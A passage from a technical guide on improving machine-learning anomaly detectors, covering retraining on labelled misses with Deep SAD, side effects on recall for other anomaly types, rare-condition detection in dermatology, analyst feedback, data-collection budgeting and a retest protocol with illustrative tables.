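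The trial can be short. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR classifiers for 10 epochs, or passes through the normal data, after 100 epochs of initial training. The team should keep all 650 recorded anomalies out of the pool, so the trial tests whether the detector improves on anomalies it has never seen. It should also reset the threshold to give the same false positive rate as before, since OE changes the scores of normal inputs too. If recall on the 52 misses doesn't improve at that threshold, trying closer outliers is a better next step than adding more of the same kind.

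## Retraining on labelled misses, and how it can create new ones

For a weakness like attribute A, the operator in the example can add its 150 labelled examples to the training data, marked as anomalies, instead of relying on auxiliary outliers. This usually fixes the weakness, but it can lower recall on anomalies the detector used to catch.

### How labelled anomalies change the objective

Deep SVDD, the detector that caught most boots but few shirts in an earlier example, trains without labelled anomalies. A network φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and training pulls those lists towards a fixed centre c. The anomaly score is the distance from c. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended this method to use labels and called the result Deep SAD. Leaving out a penalty on large network weights that both methods share, Deep SVDD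 minimizes

(1/n) × Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²,

and Deep SAD minimizes

1/(n + m) × [Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η × Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ].

The xᵢ are n unlabelled inputs, most of them normal, and the x̃ⱼ are m labelled ones. The exponent yⱼ is 1 for a labelled normal input and −1 for a labelled anomaly, so an anomaly contributes one divided by its squared distance from the centre. Training therefore pushes labelled anomalies outwards, since one at a squared distance of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum and one at 4 adds only 0.25. η sets the weight of the labelled data, and Ruff and colleagues found that leaving it at 1 worked well.

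They also tried subtracting the squared distance of each labelled anomaly. The network could then lower its loss without limit by pushing anomalies further out, so training diverged. The inverse of the squared distance can't fall below zero, which avoids this problem.

Deep SAD requires only that anomalies lie far from the centre, in any direction. An ordinary two-class classifier tends to treat anomalies as similar to one another, though they often aren't. Ruff and colleagues report that Deep SAD matched or beat competing methods in tests on images and standard benchmarks, and that just a little labelled data improved its results appreciably.

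An operator who trains on its own traffic should delete each labelled miss from the unlabelled data. Otherwise the same event appears in both sums, and one pulls it towards the centre while the other pushes it away.

Deep SAD is still in use. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) presents it as groundwork for detecting electrical arcs between a train and its overhead wire, where a small set of labelled anomalies supplements the normal data. But its results depend on the type of anomalies. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) tested it with anomalies from several classes at once, rather than the single class used in the original image tests, and its performance dropped. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the paper's own method, deep rAD, had a higher average AUROC than Deep SAD. The two were about equal when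 only 1% of the data was anomalous, and Deep SAD did best on handwritten digits.

### What happens to the other anomalies

Ye and colleagues studied how training on one kind of anomaly affects recall on the rest. They define the relative scoring bias of a retrained detector as

ξ = TPR(s′, τ′) − TPR(s, τ),

where TPR is recall, s and τ are the original detector's score and threshold, and s′ and τ′ are those of the retrained one. Both thresholds must give the same false positive rate, since otherwise the new detector could look better just by flagging more.

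ξ can be zero for a whole test set even when retraining has changed recall substantially on parts of it. Suppose the illustrative operator retrains, then tests the old and new detectors on 650 fresh anomalies with the same mix as before. Recall on the 150 with attribute A rises from 48% to 80% (ξ = +32 points), and recall on the other 500 falls from 89.6% to 80% (ξ = −9.6 points). The old detector catches 72 + 448 anomalies and the new one catches 120 + 400. Both totals are 520, so ξ for the whole set is zero.

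Ye and colleagues calculated recall separately for each type of anomaly. They compared two detectors trained on normal data alone, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, with two versions of each that also train on labelled anomalies. Deep SAD and a hypersphere classifier are based on Deep SVDD, while a supervised autoencoder and an autoencoding binary classifier are based on reconstruction error. The data were pictures of clothing, satellite images of soil and crops, and recordings of a mobile phone network under normal use and attack.

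In the clothing tests, the normal data was 6,000 pictures of tops. The detectors that used labels also trained on 600 pictures of one other class. Every threshold flagged 5% of normal pictures, and the results are averages over 100 runs. The table shows recall for Deep SVDD, which trained only on tops, and for Deep SAD with three sets of labelled anomalies.

| Class of anomaly | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, shirts and sneakers (equal shares) |
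|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine classes | 35% | 43% | 51% | 70% |

Training on shirts, which look a lot like tops, fixed the original weakness and also helped with pullovers and coats. But recall fell on five of the nine classes, and the detector went from catching nearly all boots to missing most of them. An engineer who looked only at the average would have missed these losses, because it rose by 8 points.

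The damage to boots also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points around the average of 29%. A single retraining run may give an unusually good or bad result, so it's worth repeating the training a few times before judging it.

The drop in detection also depended on the detector. After training on shirts, the two labelled autoencoders still caught 90% of boots, down from 98%, but their detection rate for trousers fell from 59% to 7% for one and 16% for the other.

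The results were most extreme on the phone network. The attacks there were either narrowband, affecting a small range of frequencies, or wideband. Deep SVDD caught almost every wideband attack and almost no narrowband ones.

| Type of attack | Deep SVDD, normal data only | Deep SAD, trained on 10 ms narrowband | Deep SAD, trained on unblocked wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms signal | 3% | 99% | 6% |
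| Narrowband, second signal | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, signal path blocked | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, signal path unblocked | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Labelling one narrowband attack fixed both kinds but lowered recall on the wideband attacks by 61 and 49 points. An attacker who had given up on wideband attacks could have gone back to them after the update.

Training on anomalies that look very different from the normal data did much less harm. Training on sneakers barely changed Deep SAD's recall on clothes that resemble tops, and training on wideband attacks barely changed its recall on narrowband ones. Ye and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, though there was at least one exception. The hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11% after it trained on sneakers. Even without doing harm, the training could fail to help where it was needed, as the detector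 trained on wideband attacks still missed about 95% of narrowband ones.

Training on deep misses usually falls into the harmful case, since deep misses often score as normal because they look normal. The detector already catches most of the anomalies that are safe to train on.

Using a variety of labelled anomalies helped a great deal. When the labelled set contained both shirts and sneakers, Deep SAD kept its gains on both and caught 95% of boots. Recall on boots was still 87% when only 10% of the labelled anomalies were sneakers. But recall on trousers fell from 32% to between 5% and 10% in every mixture. Labelling shirts and sneakers didn't prevent this because trousers were relatively unlike both.

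Labels also don't help every detector. On the satellite images, where very damp grey soil was normal and damp grey soil was an anomaly, training on labelled examples of the anomaly raised Deep SAD's recall on it from 12% to 81%. The supervised autoencoder trained on the same images still caught only 8%.

### Why training on shirts hides boots

Ye and colleagues think the harm probably comes from how much the anomaly score has to change. If labelled anomalies are close to the normal data, the network must change the score a lot to separate them, and this affects other anomalies unevenly. They don't trace this inside a network, but a small example shows how it could happen.

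Suppose a network computes two features of each picture, one for the collar and one for the outline. Among tops, the features vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The anomaly score is the sum of their squares, and a threshold of about 6.0 flags 5% of tops. The detector misses a shirt with a collar value of 2.2 and an average outline, which scores 4.8, but catches a boot with an outline value of 4, which scores 16.

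Now the engineer labels some shirts as anomalies and retrains. Shrinking the collar feature would bring shirts closer to the centre, which the new part of the loss penalizes. Shrinking the outline feature brings tops closer to the centre without affecting shirts, so training tends to shrink that feature instead. If it shrinks to a third of its size, the threshold that flags 5% of tops falls to about 4.0. The shirt still scores 4.8, so it is now flagged, but the boot scores only 1.8 and passes as normal.

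The same arithmetic suggests why distant anomalies do less harm. When an anomaly's squared distance from the centre is u, it contributes 1/u to Deep SAD's loss, and increasing u reduces the loss at a rate of 1/u². A labelled anomaly at u = 4.8 therefore affects training about eleven times as much as one at u = 16, and an anomaly that is already far away changes the network very little.

It also explains why training on a mixture of labelled classes helps. Adding a few labelled sneakers would train the network to keep the outline feature, which would also help it detect boots. But training on shirts and sneakers wouldn't necessarily preserve whatever feature distinguishes trousers.

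### Keeping the old detector

To keep the old detector's catches, the operator can run it alongside the retrained one and flag an input if either detector flags it. This combination catches everything that either detector catches alone, so on the phone network data it would catch at least 99% of the 10 ms narrowband attacks, 93% of the other narrowband attacks and 99% of both kinds of wideband attack.

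The drawback is more false alarms. Each detector flags 5% of normal inputs, so together they flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. An operator who can handle only a fixed number of alerts would have to raise both thresholds and lose some recall. That may be worthwhile when the anomalies the old detector catches score well above its threshold, as with the boot that scored 16 against a threshold of 6. Ye and colleagues didn't test this combination, so these figures are limits calculated from their results.

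### Training on many rare kinds

The clothing experiments used one or two classes of labelled anomaly, whereas Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 68 in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* Their classifier identified 26 common skin conditions from photographs, and they wanted it to flag patients who had something else. The 14,427 cases in their data also covered 199 rare conditions, some with only one case.

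They divided the rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test, with no condition in more than one group. The test therefore measured whether learning about some rare conditions helps the network detect others it has never seen. This test is harder than real use, where some of the rare conditions from training would turn up again.

Their method, called hierarchical outlier detection (HOD), gives the classifier a separate output for each of the 68 rare conditions. The anomaly score is the sum of the probabilities for all of them. If the network gives 2% to each of 30 rare conditions, the score is 60%, even though no single rare condition looks likely. The training loss is

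L = L_fine + λ × L_coarse,

where L_fine penalizes the network for choosing the wrong condition, and L_coarse penalizes it for confusing common conditions with rare ones. Without the coarse term, the network gets no credit for assigning a rare case to a different rare condition, which is the best it can do with an unseen one.

The table compares HOD with other methods that used the same pretrained network. All except the maximum softmax probability trained on the rare conditions.

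| Method | AUROC on unseen rare conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition (λ = 0) | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| HOD (λ = 0.1) | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| HOD (λ = 1) | 71.3% | 50.5% |

The benefit of the labels depended heavily on how the network used them. With the same photographs, HOD gained more than seven points and outlier exposure gained less than one. Giving the coarse term too much weight produced worse results than not training on rare conditions at all. HOD improved detection with all four of the other pretrained networks that Guha Roy and colleagues tried, but with three of them it lowered accuracy on common conditions by 2.3 to 5.3 points compared with using a single extra class.

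Adding more rare conditions to the training data improved detection.

| Rare conditions in training | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.1% |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1% |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4% |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7% |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4% |

Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and suggest that more conditions could help further. This seems a little optimistic, since the last step gained 0.7 points and results varied by about a point between runs. The number of cases also rose with the number of conditions, so the table doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Still, the gain from 17 conditions was so small that an operator with only a few types of labelled miss shouldn't expect much help with new types.

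The best results came from combining five networks, three pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs and two on unlabelled skin images. This raised AUROC to 83.0%, but in about one in six pairs of a common condition and an unseen rare one, the system still scored the common condition as more anomalous. FPR95 was 61.4%, which is high whichever class counts as positive. Both this system and a simpler one that Guha Roy and colleagues used for comparison scored some rare cases as normal, and the simpler one did better on a few rare cases.

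Results also varied between groups of patients. For conditions that could cause death or permanent impairment, AUROC rose from 81.6% with the simpler system to 89.2%. For medium-risk conditions, it rose only from 77.9% to 81.4%. AUROC was highest, at 94.3%, for patients with the darkest skin, but that figure is based on only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones.

These results are encouraging, but they don't contradict those of Ye and colleagues. Overall AUROC can rise while detection of individual conditions gets worse, just as average recall on clothing rose while the detector began to miss most of the boots. Breaking the results down by risk and skin type wouldn't reveal this, because each group mixes many conditions. The study does support training on as many kinds of anomaly as possible and holding some kinds out for testing.

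### Learning from an analyst's verdicts

Retraining in batches means waiting until enough misses have accumulated. Some detectors instead learn from each verdict an analyst gives. The detector shows the analyst the highest-scoring event, the analyst marks it as an anomaly or a false alarm, and the detector adjusts its scores before choosing the next event.

This is easiest when the score is a weighted sum of many simple scores:

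s(x) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x).

Only the weights then need to change after a verdict. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) chooses weights that put confirmed anomalies above a cut-off near the top of the ranking and false alarms below it. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the weights slightly after every verdict. It applies this method to isolation forests, which score inputs using random cuts.

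This kind of feedback works well for a detector that flags unusual but harmless events. Suppose a payment detector combines a score for the amount with a score for the time of day, each with a weight of 0.5, and flags anything above 4. A company's large payments during office hours get 8 for amount and 1 for time, for a combined score of 4.5. After analysts dismiss enough of these alerts, the weights might move to 0.3 for amount and 0.7 for time. The payments then score 3.1, so the detector no longer flags them.

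But the analysts' queue contains none of the detector's misses. Feedback may still help the detector catch a few misses that score just below the threshold, if they resemble anomalies the analysts have confirmed. It can do little for misses that score far below the threshold. A fraud that scores 1 for amount and 2 for time has a total of 1.5 with the original weights, and no weights that add up to one can raise the total above 2.

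Feedback can also create misses. A rare type of fraud that scores 9 for amount and 0 for time used to get a combined score of 4.5, so the detector flagged it. With the new weights it gets 2.7, and the detector misses it. If none of these frauds occurred while the analysts were dismissing large payments, the feedback contained no example that would have limited the change. The next one won't appear in the queue, so the analysts won't be able to correct the mistake.

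The operator can reduce this risk by also training the detector on verdicts from audits and complaints. Those verdicts need extra weight. The illustrative detector's queue produces 9,200 dismissals a day, while a random audit of 5,000 unflagged events finds about one miss. If an update counted every verdict equally, that miss would barely change the detector.

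## Deciding which new data to collect

A weak slice often needs more examples than the operator already has for retraining. Collecting data takes time and money, so an engineer should first check whether the detector lacks data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a model's errors into bias, variance and noise, which have different remedies. They studied why models make more errors on some groups of people than on others, but the method also works for a slice of anomalies.

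The trained detector is compared with two hypothetical ones. The optimal detector makes the best possible decision from the available measurements. The majority detector takes a vote among many detectors, each trained on a different training set of the same size.

| Part of the miss rate | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The optimal detector also misses these anomalies, because the measurements don't separate them from normal inputs | Measuring something new |
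| Bias | The majority detector misses anomalies that the optimal one would catch | A different or more flexible model |
| Variance | Whether a detector catches these anomalies depends on which examples were in its training set | More examples |

The slice's miss rate is a weighted sum of the three parts. For example, variance has a negative weight where most detectors are wrong, because a detector that disagrees with them is right.

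Suppose a payment system records only the amount and the time. A thief who spends an ordinary amount at an ordinary hour looks the same as the card's owner, and collecting more examples wouldn't help, but recording which device made the payment might. Chen, Johansson and Sontag found a possible case of this problem in a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Among high earners in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of women but only 16% of men. They suggest that the recorded variables explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's, and that dividing the jobs into finer categories could help.

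An engineer can estimate variance by retraining the detector on random resamples of its training data and counting how often its classification of each anomaly changes. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes, the optimal classifier is usually unavailable for comparison. Instead, the engineer can show an expert exactly the data that the detector receives. If the expert can identify the anomalies, noise isn't the main problem. The same is true of the fur seals in NINCO, which a classifier with more classes could identify.

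Resampling can also make a gap in the data look like bias. If the training data contains no examples of a certain type of fraud, the resamples won't either, so every retrained detector will miss it. Before replacing the model, the engineer should add a few dozen examples of that fraud and see whether the miss rate falls.

### Anomalies or normal data?

Fixing misses usually requires labelled anomalies from the weak slice, while fixing false alarms usually requires more varied normal data. But if all the new examples with attribute A are anomalies, the detector may learn to treat the attribute itself as a sign of an anomaly. If 5% of the illustrative detector's normal events have attribute A, or about 50,000 events a day, a rise of two percentage points in their false positive rate would add about 1,000 false alarms a day.

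The operator should therefore also collect normal events with attribute A, preferably from the same sources as the anomalies. For example, the operator might request 100 anomalies and 100 normal events with the attribute, from at least five merchants, and set aside a third of each for testing. The request should also define the attribute precisely enough for two collectors to agree on which events have it.

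Some detectors train only on normal data and can't use labelled anomalies unless the engineer changes the training method, as in Deep SAD. For these detectors, it is easier to ask for more normal data. The extra data helps most when the existing dataset is small or covers a narrow range of conditions, and least when the features don't capture what makes the anomalies different.

### Finding the gap in the training data

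Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe in *OoDAnalyzer* a classifier that failed on many photographs of cats and dogs. The failures puzzled them for several weeks, until they compared the training and test images side by side. Every cat in the training set was light and every dog was dark, but the test set contained many white dogs and black cats.

They then built a tool, OoDAnalyzer, to make this kind of comparison faster. An analyst uses it in a loop:

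1. **Find the samples.** Thirty simple classifiers, using ten kinds of image feature, each make a prediction for every test image. The tool averages their predictions and highlights images where the average is most uncertain.
2. **Compare the data.** The tool arranges images in a grid with similar ones next to each other. The analyst can view training and test images side by side or mixed in one grid, and might see a white dog surrounded by white training cats.
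3. **Name the reason.** For the white dogs, a heat map of the parts that affected the prediction covered the whole body instead of the head, which suggested that the classifier was using colour.
4. **Add data and repeat.** The analyst adds examples that fill the gap, retrains the classifier and looks again.

In a case study with five kinds of animal, a machine learning expert found four gaps in a training set of about 6,300 images and filled them one by one.

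| Images added | Accuracy afterwards | Points gained per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | – |
| 44 dark cats and 48 light dogs | 84.0% | 4.8 |
| 51 cartoons of animals | 85.6% | 3.1 |
| 400 huskies, which the classifier had taken for wolves | 88.2% | 0.7 |
| 400 tabby cats, which it had taken for tigers | 89.1% | 0.2 |

Training on the first 92 images corrected about 550 errors in a test set of 12,282. The images came from both classes, so light fur was no longer a sign of a cat, or dark fur of a dog.

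These results probably overstate the benefit, because the expert chose the new data by studying the same test images that were used to measure accuracy. The study also did not add an equal number of random photographs for comparison. It examined a classifier's mistakes on familiar animals, but an engineer can compare missed anomalies with their nearest training examples in the same way.

Some errors call for corrected labels instead of new data. In a second case study, on eye scans, a doctor examined a group of errors with no common pattern and found that 3 of the 16 nearest training images had wrong labels. Chen, Yuan and colleagues also caution that adding data doesn't always improve performance, because the features and the model matter too.

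### Dividing a labelling budget

Once the operator knows what to collect, a learning curve can help to decide how much. The curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows, and it often follows a power law,

error = b × n^(−a),

where n is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A larger exponent a means that the error falls faster.

Suppose the illustrative detector trained on 50 labelled anomalies with attribute A and misses 52% of new ones. If the exponent is 0.3, the predicted miss rate with n examples is 52% × (n/50)^(−0.3). Adding the 150 examples from the operator's records would bring the total to 200 and lower the miss rate to about 34%. Another 350 would lower it only to about 25%. With this exponent, halving the miss rate takes about ten times as many examples.

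A new label is most valuable in the slice where it prevents the most misses. If a slice has m anomalies a day and a miss rate of r, one more training example from that slice prevents about m × a × r / n misses a day. In the illustrative system, about 230 of the 1,000 daily anomalies have attribute A, so m is about 230 for that slice.

| Training examples with attribute A | Predicted miss rate | Daily misses prevented by one more example |
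|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 42% | 0.29 |
| 200 | 34% | 0.12 |
| 550 | 25% | 0.03 |

Suppose another slice, B, has 100 anomalies a day, a miss rate of 20%, 40 training examples and an exponent of 0.4. One more example of B prevents 0.20 misses a day. The operator should start by collecting examples of A, then switch to B once A has about 134. If each example of B costs twice as much as one of A, the operator should switch once A has about 228.

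Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, automate this calculation for any number of slices. If slice i has sᵢ examples and the plan adds dᵢ more at a cost of Cᵢ each, its predicted loss is Lᵢ = bᵢ(sᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ). Slice Tuner chooses the additions that minimize

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ × Σᵢ max{0, Lᵢ/L̄ − 1},

subject to Σᵢ Cᵢdᵢ = B, where B is the budget and L̄ is the average loss. The first sum favours low loss overall. The second penalizes slices that do worse than average, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. On pictures of clothing, raising λ from 0 to 10 increased the average loss from 0.284 to 0.317 but reduced the typical gap between a slice and the average from 0.160 to 0.112. An operator who faces attackers may prefer the more even result, since an attacker will look for the weakest slice.

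To fit the curves, Slice Tuner trains the model on about ten random subsets of the data and measures the loss on each slice. It samples the same percentage of every slice at once, which in a typical case reduces the number of training runs from 500 to 50. It then collects data in rounds and refits the curves between them, because new data for one slice can change the loss on others. When Tae and Whang added only pictures of white men to a collection of faces, the loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women.

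### How far to trust the curve

Chen, Johansson and Sontag add a constant δ to the power law for the noise and bias that remain with unlimited data. Without δ, the curve implies that enough data will remove every error. If δ were 20 points in the example above, the miss rate with 550 examples would be 36% instead of 25%. They warn that δ is hard to estimate at practical sample sizes. In their income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves predicted that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

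The exponent is also uncertain when there are few anomalies. Suppose an engineer trains on 25 examples, then on 50, and measures each miss rate on a separate set of 100 anomalies. Even if the true exponent is 0.3, a typical 95% interval for the estimate would run from about −0.05 to 0.65. The predicted miss rate with 550 examples would then range from 11% to 59%, so the engineer couldn't tell whether more examples help.

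Noisy curves can still be useful for comparing slices. Tae and Whang repeated their clothing test with only 30 training examples per slice and a budget for 500 more. Dividing the budget equally lowered the loss from 0.583 to 0.508, while Slice Tuner lowered it to 0.475. But they measured loss on 500 held-out examples per slice, far more than most operators have for a rare anomaly. With only dozens, it's safer to collect a small batch, measure again, and stop if the miss rate isn't falling.

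### Searching deployment data

Searching near the known misses can find some of the unlabelled anomalies in the operator's own traffic. The engineer computes features for the 78 recorded misses with attribute A and retrieves the 20 unflagged events nearest to each one. After removing duplicates, this might give reviewers 1,200 events to check. If 60 of these are anomalies, reviewers find one in every 20 checks, compared with one in 4,950 for a random audit. The other 1,140 are also useful training data because they are normal events that closely resemble anomalies.

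As in the search for suitable outliers, the features should come from a network other than the detector. The results can't be used to estimate recall, because the search selects events near known misses and will rarely find other kinds of misses.

### Learning from traffic without labels

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) uses unlabelled traffic without human review. Its method, WOODS, needs a clean set of normal inputs and an unlabelled mixture containing an unknown share of anomalies. It trains the detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of the clean inputs and keeping the classifier's loss below a limit.

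This works because false alarms are limited. Suppose anomalies make up 10% of the mixture (π = 10%) and the detector may flag at most 5% of normal inputs (α = 5%). Normal inputs make up the other 90% of the mixture, so false alarms can make up at most 4.5% of it. Once the detector reaches that limit, it can flag more inputs only by catching anomalies.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues mixed normal images from CIFAR-100 with anomalies, which made up 10% of each mixture. The anomalies in a mixture were either the same kind as in the test or random images from the web. The table shows the share of anomalies missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

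| Anomalies in the test | Same kind in the mixture | Random web images in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| Textures | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 11.5% | 54.3% |

When the mixtures contained matching anomalies, WOODS did much better than outlier exposure, which missed 18.9% of anomalies on average with the same mixtures. When they contained random images instead, WOODS was only slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, which uses no mixture and missed 59.6%. WOODS therefore suits anomalies that recur, such as a fraud that continues from month to month, but protects much less against new ones.

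Later methods also learn from a mixture. *Medix* (2025) extracts likely anomalies from it by looking for inputs with unusual gradients, the changes that each input would make to the network during training. *LoD* (2025) argues that traffic is free to collect and reflects the anomalies a detector will really face, which a set of auxiliary outliers may not. Traffic reflects future anomalies only while the anomalies stay the same, and benchmarks often keep them the same. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), for example, mixed house numbers into the training data and then tested on house numbers.

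The rarity of anomalies is a bigger obstacle for the illustrative operator, whose traffic is only 0.1% anomalous. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues reduced the share of anomalies in the mixture from 50% to 5%, the detector missed 62% of anomalies instead of 45%, even with matching anomalies. The error term in their theoretical guarantee is inversely proportional to the share of anomalies, so it is 100 times larger at 0.1% than at 10%. Offsetting that would take roughly 10,000 times as much data, because sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size.

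*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* independently tested WOODS on photographs of apple leaves, using a mixture in which about half the images were anomalies. These were varied photographs of other things. The test most relevant to an orchard was recognizing flowers as anomalies.

| Method | Use of the 1,600 outliers | AUROC on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | 41.5% |
| WOODS | Unlabelled, in the mixture | 76.2% |
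| Energy-based fine-tuning | Labelled as outliers | 95.2% |
| Extra class for anomalies | Labelled as outliers | 99.9% |

Labelling the outliers made a large difference, although the methods also differed in other ways and the tuning was limited. WOODS was also hard to train. In early runs, its penalty for breaking the limits grew out of control and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Fixing this involved capping the penalty and raising the false alarm limit from 5% to 10%. An operator who can label about a thousand examples should probably do that first.

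### Asking people and generating examples

People can supply anomalies that the traffic doesn't contain. An engineer can deliberately scratch a part, or ask a fraud investigator to write the messages a fraudster might send. Tae and Whang paid online workers four cents for each face they found of a requested sex and race. The average time to find one ranged from 68 seconds for Black men to 105 seconds for Indian women, so their system, Slice Tuner, used a cost about one and a half times as high for the second group. Tae and Whang also had to filter out duplicates and faces from the wrong group.

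Staged examples, like auxiliary outliers, can let a detector learn shortcuts. If every scratched part is photographed on the same bench, the detector may learn to recognize the bench instead of the scratches, so the engineer should photograph undamaged parts there too.

Software can also enlarge a small collection by making altered copies. In the eye-scan study, a doctor found 57 scans of a type missing from the training data, and altered copies brought the total to 640. Adding them raised accuracy from 90.5% to 93.0%. But the copies repeat the original patients' symptoms, so they add less variety than scans from 640 patients would.

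A generative model can produce entirely new examples, but reviewers have to check that each one is really an anomaly. The detector may also learn to recognize traces that the generator leaves in its output. As with the bench, the operator can reduce this risk by generating normal examples with the same model. The test set should consist of real anomalies, since a detector that catches generated ones may still miss real ones.

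### Does targeted collection beat random collection?

Targeted data collection doesn't always outperform broader sampling, and *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the question of when it does as open. The answer depends partly on how many examples can be labelled. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) compared random labelling with four rules for choosing which examples to label. When 10% of the training data was labelled, all four rules did substantially better than random labelling. At 30%, the error rates of all five methods were within 0.08 percentage points of one another, and random labelling had the lowest balanced error, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

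The measured benefit of a targeted plan also depends on the method it is compared with. *Mapping on a Budget* (2025) simulated an extra round of data collection for models that make predictions about places, when travel makes some locations more expensive to sample. Its optimized plans did better than the default method of sampling more heavily from areas already in the survey. But choosing clusters of locations at random was competitive with the optimized plans.

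The largest advantage for planning comes from a simulation. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) divided a $500 budget among data sources with different costs and different mixes of groups. The resulting classifier's error rate was about 2 percentage points above the best possible, compared with more than 20 points for two simpler plans. Real operators have less information, since they rarely know in advance which groups a source will supply. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) gives a way to rank sources before buying any labels, but it assumes they differ from the target randomly. A source that lacks one kind of fraud differs systematically, so the ranking may not be reliable for it.

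In Slice Tuner's main comparison on real data, the gains were modest. With the same budget, its average loss was 1% to 4% lower than when collecting equal amounts for every slice, and the gaps between slices were 5% to 25% smaller. On one dataset, collecting equal amounts took 15% to 100% more data to reach the same loss. Tae and Whang didn't test collecting data in proportion to what each slice already had, which is closest to random sampling, because they considered it strictly worse.

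None of these experiments involved anomalies as rare as one in 1,000. The illustrative operator would have to label about 2.2 million random events to find 500 anomalies with attribute A. Some targeting is therefore unavoidable, and the operator can either spend the budget on one slice or spread it over many kinds of anomaly. Spreading it is safer if the slice's learning curve is uncertain. It also reduces the risk that training on one kind of anomaly will make the detector miss others. Some of the budget should still go to random audits, because a targeted search starts from misses that somebody has already found.

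## Checking that retraining fixed the failure without causing others

Retraining can fix the misses it targets and still create new ones, as when Ye and colleagues taught a detector to catch shirts and it began to miss most boots. Before deployment, the operator has to find out whether the weak slice improved on anomalies the detector has never seen, and whether recall fell anywhere else. A retest can do this in six steps:

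1. Before retraining, set aside about a third of the anomalies in every slice.
2. After retraining, reset the threshold so that the new detector has the same false positive rate as the old one.
3. Run both detectors on the same held-back anomalies.
4. Report the result for every slice, not just the weak one.
5. Measure recall on types of anomaly that the training data left out altogether.
6. Audit a fresh sample of live traffic.

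The held-back anomalies should include ones that the old detector caught. A test set made up only of its misses can't show any new misses, so the retrained detector would look at least as good even if it had become worse at catching other anomalies. Related anomalies should stay on the same side of the split. If one fraud ring's 20 payments were divided between training and test, the test would partly measure how well the detector catches a ring it was trained on. Röchner and colleagues warn that a random split of a dataset with very few anomalies can leave some types entirely out of one side, which is a reason to split each type separately.

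For the second step, the engineer needs normal events that neither detector trained on. The illustrative detector flags 0.92% of normal events, so a sample of 100,000 would produce about 920 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would produce only about nine, and the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.7%.

Matching the overall rate can hide a change in which normal events trigger false alarms. If retraining tripled the false positive rate on normal events with attribute A, the daily total could still be 9,200 if the detector flagged fewer other normal events at the new threshold. The operator should therefore also break down false alarms by slice.

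### The comparison on the illustrative detector

Suppose the operator has collected enough anomalies to hold back 650, in the same proportions as its original records. Of these, 150 have attribute A, and the other 500 are split evenly among five types.

| Illustrative type | Anomalies | Old detector's misses | New detector's misses | Newly caught | Newly missed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
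| A | 150 | 78 | 30 | 52 | 4 | < 0.0001 |
| C | 100 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| D | 100 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 8 | 0.23 |
| E | 100 | 10 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| F | 100 | 9 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 0.23 |
| G | 100 | 8 | 21 | 2 | 15 | 0.002 |
| All except A | 500 | 52 | 80 | 14 | 42 | 0.0002 |
| All | 650 | 130 | 110 | 66 | 46 | 0.07 |

Total misses fall from 130 to 110, so recall rises from 80% to 83%. But the new detector catches four of the six types less often than the old one did, and it misses 21% of type G instead of 8%.

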